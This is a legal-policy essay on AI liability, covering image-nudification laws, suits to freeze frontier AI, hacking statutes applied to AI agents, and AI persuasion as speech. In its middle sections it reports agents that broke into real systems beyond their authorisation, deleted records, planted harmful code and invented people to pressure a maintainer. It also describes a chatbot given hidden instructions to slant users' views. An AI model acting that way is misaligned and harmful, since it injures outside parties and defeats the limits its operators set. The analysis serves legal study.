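Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove what went on inside the company. The company also has a reason to improve a filter that is already reasonably good. But the cheapest way to avoid a $50 million penalty may be to refuse to edit any photograph of a person, including harmless edits to wedding pictures.

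The Supreme Court dealt with a similar drawback in *Smith v. California* (1959). Los Angeles had made it a crime for a bookseller to keep an obscene book in the shop, even without knowing what was in it. The Court struck down the ordinance because sellers would stock only books they had inspected, and the public would lose access to many lawful ones. In 1974 it also barred states from imposing civil liability without fault for libel.

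xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued three days before Minnesota's law took effect, arguing that it was an overbroad ban on speech based on content. Masnick (2026), of the technology blog Techdirt, has no sympathy for Musk or for these tools, but thinks the company is right. He compares the new law with an older Minnesota statute against distributing private sexual images without consent. The state's supreme court upheld that one in 2020 under strict scrutiny. It relied on the fact that the statute punished only people who distributed an image intentionally, without the subject's consent, when they knew or should have known that the subject expected privacy. Seven exemptions, such as those for medical treatment and matters of public interest, narrowed it further.

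Masnick's comparison is strong, though *Smith* applies less well to an image tool than to a bookshop. A bookseller can't read every book, but a company can use software to check every picture before showing it to the user. The company's own machines also produce the picture, so it is more closely connected to the harm than a bookseller is to a novel.

In September 2026 a federal district judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on image "nudification" while xAI's case continued. He found "without hesitation that the balance of equities weighs heavily in favor of the state", as Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports. The balance of equities compares the harm each side would suffer from the court's order. Courts consider it along with other factors when deciding whether to block a law temporarily, and the refusal was not a final ruling that the law is constitutional.

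xAI appealed to the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states. On October 2 the court suspended the law for the duration of the appeal, in a single sentence that gave no reasons. It still has to decide whether the district judge should have blocked the law, and it may settle the question of mental state along the way. A ruling for xAI would matter less for AI agents that hack. A company that is strictly liable for break-ins may restrict its agents' access to other people's computers, but it has no reason to suppress pictures or opinions.

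The Minnesota case poses a problem for people who would regulate only harmful uses. The state did most of what they recommend, targeting a specific harm without regulating training, but its law still faces a serious First Amendment challenge because the harmful output is a picture. A rule on how developers secure or test their models might be easier to defend in court. Casado's side could answer that Minnesota should have penalised the people who make and spread the images instead of the toolmaker. The older statute took roughly that approach and survived.

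### The suit to stop frontier development

If existing law is good enough, it might also be able to stop AI development. The consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits tested this idea on November 12, 2026, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices in general terms and does not mention AI.

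The complaint lists five practices, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

1. recursive self-improvement
2. developing AGI or superintelligence
3. deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
4. deploying systems that hack other people's computers
5. deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The fourth is the closest to conduct that statutes already forbid. The second concerns what the companies are trying to build, and no law in force forbids them to build it. The plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, the legal term for an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or comfort of the community, such as a factory polluting a river.

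The California nonprofits want a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best ones on the day of filing. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that they also want the judge to stop AI systems from independently conducting or directing research into more capable AI.

Much of the complaint consists of the companies' own warnings. Amodei, for instance, has put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. Such statements are useful evidence that the companies knew of a danger. But a chief executive's estimate doesn't show that any particular training run will harm anyone.

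The suit faces several obstacles. A claim that a business practice is "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law must rest on a violation of some other law, and for development itself the main candidate is nuisance. Judges can order a stop to a nuisance that hasn't happened yet, but they normally want proof that it is likely and fairly near. Lawyers were already sceptical of suits over future AI disasters before this one was filed, as the Law360 title *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon? Not So Fast* suggests. The past break-ins give the plaintiffs more solid evidence, though they support an order about containment better than an order to stop all progress.

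The plaintiffs must also show standing. Since 2004, private parties have been able to sue under this law only if they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. Irreplaceable Education Fund, the first-named plaintiff, says it moved resources from other work to deal with AI risks. That could be enough, because in 2023 the California Supreme Court let a medical association rely on staff time it had spent responding to an insurer's policy, provided the work served its existing mission and wasn't just preparation for the lawsuit.

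The order itself would be hard to write because "more capable" is ambiguous. A new model might be better at chemistry and worse at hacking, and the judge would need some way to decide whether the company had disobeyed. Hernandez's criticism of vague bans applies fully here. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of safety problems substantial but says it does not prove that a court may suspend a whole line of technology. He adds that the complaint tends to treat a poor understanding of models as an inability to control them, although people also use aircraft and medicines whose behavior nobody can predict with certainty. California judges may also decline unfair-competition cases that would require them to set complex economic policy, and a freeze on five of the world's leading AI developers surely comes close to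 that.

The companies could also make a First Amendment argument, and its strength would depend on whether a court saw development as conduct. No judge had ruled on any of these points by mid-November.

Public officials are in a better position to sue. Bonta's suit also relies on the Unfair Competition Law and on nuisance, but he doesn't have to show that he lost money, and California law expressly lets public officials sue to end a public nuisance. The act he alleges is also narrower. He says OpenAI tested models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, though it knew they were dangerous, and misled the public about its safeguards. A judge could remedy that by ordering better containment and monitoring, without deciding how capable any model may become.

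Other states have asked for more. Florida wants a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Eight more states sued the company in October, mainly over harm to users, and want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure the models are aligned with human values. Bernard and Hendrix point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, but that the states filed them separately. Different judges could therefore give OpenAI different instructions about the same model.

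General law can even work against efforts to slow AI development. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google under antitrust law for publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier". The users say this agreement to slow down together illegally restrained competition.

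## Who acts when an AI agent breaks into a computer

Hacking is already a crime in most countries and hardly anyone calls it speech, so a law against harmful uses should work best against it. But legislatures wrote hacking laws with human intruders in mind. If a company gives an AI agent an innocent task and the agent breaks into a stranger's system to finish it, a prosecutor can show the break-in happened but may not find anyone who intended it.

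### What the hacking statutes require

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which covers practically any computer connected to the internet. The British one is the Computer Misuse Act 1990. These are the offences that come closest to an agent's break-in:

| Offence | What the defendant does | What the defendant has in mind |
|---|---|---|
| US: obtaining information | Accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information | Intends the access |
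| US: reckless damage | Accesses a computer without authorisation and damages data or a system | Intends the access and is reckless about the damage |
| UK: unauthorised access | Makes a computer perform any function | Intends to get at a program or data, and knows the access is unauthorised |
| UK: impairing a computer | Does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer | Knows the act is unauthorised, and intends the impairment or is reckless about it |

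Recklessness is enough only for the damage. A lesser American offence requires no fault regarding the damage, but it still requires intentional access.

This is a problem for the theory that Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) proposed in *AI Gone Rogue* after OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. They argue that a company may be reckless if it switches off the safeguards on a model built to find software flaws and leaves it a link to the outside world. Recklessness is a plausible basis for liability for the damage, but they say little about who intended the access.

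One of their precedents is *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. Robert Morris meant his program to enter computers he had no right to enter, but he misjudged how fast it would spread. The court held that prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the access. So a program's independence is no defence for someone who wanted it to break in, but the case gives prosecutors little support for convicting someone who didn't intend a break-in.

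Courts also have to decide who "accesses" a computer when an AI agent connects to it. The first appeals ruling on this question concerned Comet, a Perplexity web browser with an assistant that can shop for users. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its store, sued in November 2025 and won an injunction in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction on August 4, 2026. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court read "whoever" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) to mean a person and treated the assistant, "however advanced", as a tool. The customer's own browser contacted Amazon, so it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", as quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

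The judges said they were not creating a new legal regime for agents. Ropes & Gray point out that the judges did not decide what happens when a company's servers contact a stranger's computer directly, as an agent running in a data centre would. If a court applied the same reasoning there, the company operating the agent would probably count as accessing the computer. But a tool has no intentions that a court could attribute to its owner, so the ruling helps identify who acted but does not make intent easier to prove.

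The British Act largely avoids the first problem. Starting an agent makes a computer perform a function, and the defendant need not have intended to access any particular machine. The prosecutor still has to prove that the defendant intended to gain access and knew it was unauthorised.

### A break-in that nobody ordered

Suppose an employee of an insurance company asks an agent to compare hospital prices. The insurer runs the agent on its own servers, using a model licensed from an AI developer. Some of the prices are behind a hospital's login. The agent gets past the login, copies the files and deletes a few records along the way.

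To convict the employee, who is the user, a prosecutor would have to show that she intended the agent to enter the hospital's system without permission. That would be easy if she had typed "get past the login if you have to". Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) treats such a case as an ordinary crime committed with a new tool. If she asked only for a price comparison, she almost certainly committed no offence, unless she watched the agent enter the hospital's system and let it carry on.

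The insurer, as deployer, chose the agent's permissions and could read its logs. Alston & Bird think the hard question in such cases is whether a vague instruction to a capable agent made a break-in foreseeable enough to count as knowing participation. That stretches the word "knowing", since foreseeing a risk is normally recklessness or negligence. The American doctrine of wilful blindness fits better, because it treats people as knowing a fact if they strongly suspect it and deliberately avoid confirming it. A manager who turned off the agent's logs after hearing that it bypassed logins would risk being treated as knowing about the break-ins.

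The hospital could also sue. A civil claim under the CFAA requires a violation of the statute, so the hospital would face the same difficulty over intent. An ordinary negligence claim requires only carelessness, and a recent California law prevents defendants from escaping liability solely because the AI acted autonomously. But the hospital would still have to prove carelessness, and *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) notes that courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases. The cost of investigating a break-in may well be such a loss.

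The developer is further removed from the break-in. Criminal liability for helping with a crime generally requires that someone committed one, and here there may be no crime. Britain also makes it an offence to supply a program believing that it is likely to be used for hacking. This might cover a developer that knowingly sold a model to criminals, but not one that licensed it to an insurer. In the United States, the CFAA expressly rules out civil claims under the Act for negligently designed software, so the hospital would have to rely on general negligence or product liability law. The developer would reply that nobody could have foreseen this particular break-in. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that such reasoning misplaces responsibility when it relies on how novel or obscure the causal path was.

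It is therefore quite possible that nobody committed a crime, just as nobody is guilty when a well-maintained car's brakes fail without warning. But that result becomes harder to accept when the same kind of failure keeps happening. Alston & Bird say their hardest case, in which nobody anticipated the agent's behaviour, assumes no similar incidents beforehand. After the summer of 2026, few companies running capable agents could say there had been none.

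### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Coker reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) that on June 19, 2026, the agent broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, after failing to get non-public data from another agency. It retrieved both public and non-public files. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

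OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12 during a review of billions of past runs, but the company didn't notify Australia until September 10, 83 days after the break-in. It sent the warning to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it the next day. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the model had seen patients' records or deleted anything. The Queenslander reported in *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) that the company called the incident unintentional, apologised and promised an Australian task force.

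Australia's basic offence of unauthorised access requires a person to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised, so it has the same gap as the British and American laws. The government ordered a review and on November 10 accepted all 18 of its recommendations. The review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents and examine options for a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

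### Anthropic's four intrusions

Anthropic authorised its models to break into only fictional targets, during hacking tests built by an outside partner. It told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up left them connected to the internet. None of the instructions specified which systems the models were allowed to attack, and in four incidents models got into real organisations' systems. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records.

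In July, Anthropic reported that the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise, and described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to bad behaviour by the models. It later withdrew much of that explanation. In a fuller assessment, it found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated while it planted harmful software in a public repository and reached a security company's database. Investigators reran the episode from various points with stronger clues that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour changed little until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when there were clues that it had no authorisation.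 An internal research model stopped on its own in the original episode once it realised that its target was real, but it usually continued in reruns.

Anthropic notified the affected organisations and gave METR, an independent evaluator with no power to bring charges, wide access to investigate. An executive order of June 2 had already told the Justice Department to give priority to hacking cases involving AI agents, and that instruction might apply here. But the order created no new offence, and Cohen and colleagues wrote in August that no court had yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. California's attorney general avoided that question in November by suing OpenAI over its tests under consumer and nuisance law.

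### The British government's own test

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing seven models on simulated networks. It had switched off the developers' hacking filters and turned on internet access so that the models could download tools and AISI could see what they were capable of. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of those runs involved Mythos 5, which took such action in about one in five of its 43 runs.

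In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real software project and invented people to put pressure on its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI's staff stopped the tests within an hour of the first alert and found no evidence of resulting harm. They had not told the agent to avoid deceiving people or to leave outsiders alone, because they hadn't thought this necessary. In some runs, a faulty prompt also suggested that the task could not be solved within its limits.

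AISI concluded that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour, but said it hadn't anticipated anything so severe. The software blogger Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet and the missing filters. He said this after the event, but a court deciding whether an operator had been careless would have to choose between these views.

Anthropic, which developed Mythos 5, distinguished this incident from its own. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that AISI had given the model internet access on purpose. But Anthropic didn't blame only the set-up, and in October it called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The government's response came mainly from AISI, which disclosed the incident, worked with GitHub to clean up after the agent and promised tighter network controls and live monitoring. AISI was reporting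 on its own test rather than being investigated by an outside body, though it said it also intended to bring in METR.

Some of what the agent did may not legally count as hacking. Creating false accounts broke GitHub's terms of service, but a breach of terms does not by itself prove unauthorised access under the CFAA. A planted program that got into somebody's computer would be a much clearer case of unauthorised access.

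### Judging risky agents by an objective standard

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, the legal scholars Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, rather than look for actual intent. Where a law normally requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness, the people who design, maintain or use the program would have to show reasonable care instead.

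They argue that courts examine what people actually thought mainly to protect their liberty and to avoid deterring lawful behaviour. A program has no such liberty. They also say a business shouldn't owe less care because it has replaced an employee with software. In the hospital case, the court would ask whether a careful insurer would have let its agent try other people's logins.

The main objection to the proposal is that a person would go to prison, not the program, so the reasons for requiring a guilty mind still apply to the defendant. A careless employee could be convicted of hacking. The Ninth Circuit had a similar worry in the Amazon case, where a broad reading of the CFAA might have made people criminals for using an AI browser. The proposal is much more attractive for damages, and the examples that Ayres and Balkin work through, defamation and copyright, are mostly civil matters.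 Applying it to hacking would probably mean amending the CFAA or suing under other law.

### Placing duties on the agent

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law should treat an AI agent as a "legal actor", which can act and owe duties without having rights. They accept that we should blame the stabber and not the knife, but they think it would be reasonable to require a knife to retract its blade if it could do so and could tell that somebody was about to use it for murder. Developers and users would keep their own responsibilities, including a duty to make sure their agents follow the law.

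*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that this proposal builds on ordinary agency law. Employees who break into a building on their boss's orders are still burglars, and the law relies on that to stop bosses from committing crimes through other people. An AI agent that obeys every order removes this check. Kolt predicts in *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) that AI agents will become subjects of law in practice as they make important decisions and act in the world.

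According to O'Keefe and colleagues, courts could infer an AI agent's mental state from its instructions, training and written reasoning, much as they already infer people's intentions from their circumstances. If that failed, a legislature could create separate offences for agents, based only on whether a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm.

A court that relied on Mythos 5's written reasoning might have concluded, as Anthropic first did, that the model honestly believed it was in a simulation. O'Keefe and colleagues had warned that such reasoning may not be accurate. But Anthropic could rerun the episode with different evidence, which is impossible with a human suspect, so in some respects an agent's state of mind may be easier to study than a person's.

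The bigger objection is that an agent has no money to pay a fine and no liberty to lose. Any penalty has to fall on a person or company, so in practice the agent's duty becomes a standard for the people who build and run it. The proposal partly allows for this, since it would require agents meant for high-stakes uses to be tested for compliance with the law before they are deployed. It argues most confidently for covering agents in government, where officials' immunity can make lawsuits a weak deterrent, and leaves open what to require of private companies.

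Obeying existing law may also not be enough to prevent harm. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when people do them but harmful at an AI system's speed or scale. This matters less for break-ins, which are illegal regardless of speed or scale.

### Making developers pay, or punishing a failure to prevent

A third approach is to make developers liable for harm their models cause to third parties, even if nobody intended it. The draft SAFE AI Act in Congress takes this approach. A 2025 Rhode Island bill, which O'Keefe and colleagues cite, would have made certain developers strictly liable for some injuries to third parties when a model did something that would be a crime or a civil wrong if a person did it. Strict liability puts the cost on the developer, who is often the only party able to retrain the model.

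But the developer may not control how others use the model. AISI, not Anthropic, chose to run its test with an open internet connection and missing filters. Making Anthropic pay for everything that followed would give the tester less reason to be careful, but making it pay nothing would ignore how often its model misbehaved compared with the others. A sensible law would probably split the cost between the two, which would bring back some of the argument about fault that strict liability was supposed to avoid.

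Australia's possible "failure to prevent" offence would make a company criminally liable for its own omission. Australia already has such an offence for foreign bribery. A company is guilty if an associate pays a bribe for its benefit, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the company's directors wanted the bribe. Legislators couldn't copy this law unchanged for AI agents, because it depends on a human associate having committed an offence, and an AI agent's break-in may not involve one. They would have to define the result the agent must not cause without referring to anyone's guilty mind.

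There is also a case for not designing a new scheme. *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* argues that nobody can foresee every complication and that agency law should adapt as cases arise. The narrow ruling in Amazon's case shows how that can work when a large company notices a problem and can afford to sue. It works less well for victims who don't know anything has happened. According to Cohen and colleagues, two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure hadn't detected the intrusions themselves.

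### Whether running the agent is the act to regulate

These incidents strengthen the case for a rule about running agents. Nobody seems to have intended the break-ins, but people deliberately started capable models without their usual safeguards. A statute could regulate that step without requiring proof of intent to hack. It would also cover internal research and testing, where all these incidents took place.

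Most of AISI's 122 runs went as planned, and Anthropic thinks its models would be unlikely to behave as they did in ordinary use, where they have more safeguards and aren't carrying out cyberattacks. The evidence therefore doesn't support treating every agent as dangerous. The danger came from a combination of ability, missing safeguards and a way to reach other people's computers, so a rule would do better to specify those conditions than to require a licence for every agent.

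Even then, the law would be difficult to draft. A rule limited to hacking tests would not have covered the Medicare break-in, because that agent was researching medical spending. A ban on deliberately connecting unsafeguarded models to the internet would not have covered Anthropic's four incidents, because the company thought its models were isolated. To cover them, the law would have to require operators to check the isolation, or hold them responsible when it failed. A complete ban on internet access would have stopped AISI from testing models under conditions closer to those of a real attack, and such tests give a government useful information. The law could still permit them if the models could reach only a short list of sites and somebody was watching.

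## Whether mass persuasion by AI is conduct or speech

Rules that keep AI agents out of other people's computers don't restrict a model that only talks to people. Suppose a campaign runs a chatbot that talks voters out of supporting a new tax. Running the chatbot is an act, as training a model is, but so is printing a million leaflets, and American law protects few activities more firmly than trying to win votes.

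Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a speaker may call for crimes unless the speaker means to bring about imminent lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. A government also can't usually argue that it objects only to the words' effect on people. In 1992 the Supreme Court struck down a Georgia county's parade fee, which could rise with the expected cost of policing a hostile crowd. The Court wrote, "Listeners' reaction to speech is not a content-neutral basis for regulation," and changing one's mind is a reaction to speech. Calling the words something else doesn't help the government either, as Colorado found in *Chiles*.

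A legislature worried about AI persuasion therefore has to find something in the method that it could forbid regardless of the message. How hard it should try depends on how well the persuasion works.

### What the experiments found

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In three of their four experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved it.

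| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them.

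The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. A model limited to human length and speed did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Inaccurate claims correlated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell the two apart.

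In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7p, and the AI increased it by 21p.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) also found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants in total. But people in studies like these have agreed to discuss a policy, while in ordinary life they mostly ask chatbots about other things.

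*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,160 registered voters used a chatbot the researchers had built. The voters had four weeks to get used to it, and for the next eight weeks the researchers paid them to have at least ten conversations a week. In one group, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Another group used the chatbot without that instruction and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

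The open conversation moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points in the intended direction. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, which was within the margin of error. On a finer, three-question scale, the covert effect was barely detectable, at about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

The covert campaign had few opportunities to persuade users. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten users in that group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to steer people towards economic topics. The views of users who did encounter it shifted only slightly more. The group also seems to have noticed something, because it rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

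In a side experiment, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had a hidden instruction to present it favourably. The conversations shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and more than half of the shift remained three weeks later. The initial shift was five times the effect of covert persuasion on opinions about basic income, which suggests that a hidden slant works better on some subjects than on others.

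The 21-point shift from the open conversation applies only to people who have it. If one voter in 20 did, overall support would move by $0.05 \times 21 \approx 1$ point, about as much as the covert campaign achieved in two months. One point can decide a close vote, so the danger is real, especially just before polling day. But these results don't suggest that a company can quietly change a whole country's mind by editing a chatbot's instructions. Velez and colleagues deliberately used a restrained instruction and didn't train the models to be more persuasive, so a determined company might have a larger effect, though it would also be more likely to get caught.

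In court, a government could cite Hackenburg and colleagues to show that AI models can persuade people, and its opponents could reply that the opportunity rarely arises in practice. The models also seem to persuade by giving people more information, which would make the government's case harder because informing people is among the most respectable methods of persuasion.

### Whose speech a chatbot's answer is

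A government could avoid much of this if a chatbot's answers weren't protected speech. Peter Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that they aren't, because nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. The AI has no constitutional rights. Its developer built it to say almost anything, can't predict its answers, and would reject many of them, so they are no more the developer's speech than a child's remarks are the parents'. The answers aren't the users' speech either, since users ask questions to hear something they haven't already thought of. A company's speech rights derive from those of the people in it, so it can't claim protection for answers that are none of those people's speech.

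Salib thinks the First Amendment is still relevant, because people have an interest in listening even to speakers who have no rights, and because they use AI as a tool for their own speech. Laws that burden listening or tools face less demanding tests, such as intermediate scrutiny.

His opponents identify several possible rights-holders. Corbin Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output is speech and not conduct. On a panel run by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), he first pointed to the listener, saying that an American has the right to read Aristotle even though Aristotle has no First Amendment rights. He also pointed to the developer's choices, such as whether a model has a sense of humour and how strongly it pushes back when a user seems to be wrong.

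The best precedent for listeners' rights is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A federal law made the Post Office hold back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The Supreme Court struck the law down because it burdened the addressee, without deciding whether the foreign senders had any rights.

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute replies that such cases involved human speakers, and points out that a court has refused to recognise a right to listen to captive macaques. It adds that since a 2024 ruling, listeners must show a specific interest in specific speech before they can sue. That point is fair, but a paying customer who loses access to a chatbot could probably show such an interest. The macaque case seems a weak comparison, because people do consult chatbots about questions such as how to vote.

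Others rely on the Supreme Court's video-game ruling, *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). The Court reasoned that games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, as books do, and through the player's interaction with the virtual world. A chatbot playing a character has much in common with such a game. Salib would distinguish the two because a game's designer can put their own story into the software.

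EFF warns that if outputs had no protection, the government might ban chatbots that criticise the administration. That objection would be strong against a theory that gave users no rights, but under Salib's theory users keep their rights as listeners, so such a ban should fail for much the same reason as the postal law did. The two sides do disagree about broad safety rules, such as one against outputs that help people make weapons, where the level of scrutiny could decide the case.

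Salib's argument is weakest for the kind of persuasion that worries people most. When a campaign instructs a chatbot to argue against a tax, the campaign has chosen the message. It doesn't know each sentence in advance, but neither does a candidate who hires a speechwriter. His argument applies much better to an ordinary question put to a general-purpose chatbot, or to an agent that is told to maximise clicks and chooses political content on its own.

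### The ruling in Garcia

The best-known American ruling on AI outputs came from Anne Conway, a trial judge in Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that he had become dependent on one of its chatbots, which played a character from *Game of Thrones*.

The company asked the judge to dismiss the case. According to AEI's *Free speech or culpable conduct when role playing chatbots allegedly harm minors*, it argued that courts had consistently thrown out similar suits against media companies, and that users had a right to receive the chatbot's words. Garcia answered that speech needs a speaker with intentions, relying partly on an old appeals case that mentions the rights of a talking cat. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*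 reports that the company's lawyers dismissed the passage as "three cursory sentences in a humorous footnote".

On May 21, 2025, Conway let most of the claims proceed. She accepted that the company could assert its users' rights as listeners. But she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", because the company had compared its chatbots to video games and social media without explaining how they were alike. She drew on Justice Barrett's doubts in *Moody* about decisions a company hands over to an AI tool. She allowed product liability claims over defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, but not over the ideas expressed in it.

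Conway did not hold that chatbot outputs are unprotected or say what test a law restricting them would face. She left the company free to raise the issue again once there was more evidence. People who cite the case as proof that AI output isn't speech overstate the ruling.

The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thinks the judge was plainly wrong, because stringing words together is speech. He thinks the real question was who was speaking, and that the company weakened its position by relying on the rights of a listener who had come to harm. He also calls the line between an app's defects and its ideas illusory, because design is part of a developer's expression. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) similarly argues that the judge wrongly presumed that outputs weren't expressive.

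Goldman is persuasive about the chatbot's words, but less so about the app's design. A jury wouldn't need to consider anything the chatbot wrote to decide whether the app should have checked users' ages. Garcia's complaint about characters with human mannerisms is harder to separate from their dialogue.

No higher court resolved the matter. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle this and several other suits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court then dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). That July, Navaroli (2026) wrote in *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* that American courts had given no definitive guidance. The issue has since come up in a suit over a mass shooting at Florida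 State University. The widow of one victim says that ChatGPT helped the killer plan the attack and that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

### Features a law could target

Because it is uncertain whether outputs are speech, a cautious legislature would write a persuasion law that could survive even if they are. Fraud is the easiest target. In 2003 the Supreme Court let Illinois sue telemarketers who kept 85 per cent of what they raised for a veterans' charity and allegedly misled donors about it. To win a fraud case, a state has to prove that the defendant knowingly lied about something important and meant to mislead. A person who told an AI fundraiser to lie would have no First Amendment defence. If the model made up facts without being told to, the state would have the same trouble proving intent that prosecutors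 have with break-ins.

Fraud law also protects money much better than votes. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, because a statement doesn't lose First Amendment protection merely by being false. Four years later, an appeals court struck down Ohio's ban on false campaign statements. So the law can restrict a chatbot that tricks a pensioner out of their savings, but it may not be able to restrict one that misstates a candidate's record, unless the candidate can sue for defamation.

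Impersonation is nearly as good a target. In January 2024 a political consultant, Steve Kramer, sent thousands of New Hampshire voters calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them to skip the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million for disguising where the calls came from, which is an offence whatever the caller says. A state jury later acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. Courts may block a broader rule if it also covers satire. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on election deepfakes after the maker of a Kamala Harris parody sued. A statute that covers only impersonations meant to be believed would be safer.

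California was also early in regulating undisclosed bots. A 2018 law forbids using a bot online to mislead a person in the state about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of its messages, if the purpose is to make a sale or influence a vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot isn't liable. In 1995 the Supreme Court protected a woman's right to hand out unsigned leaflets about a school tax. A campaigner can comply with the California law and still stay anonymous, because a bot label doesn't identify anyone.

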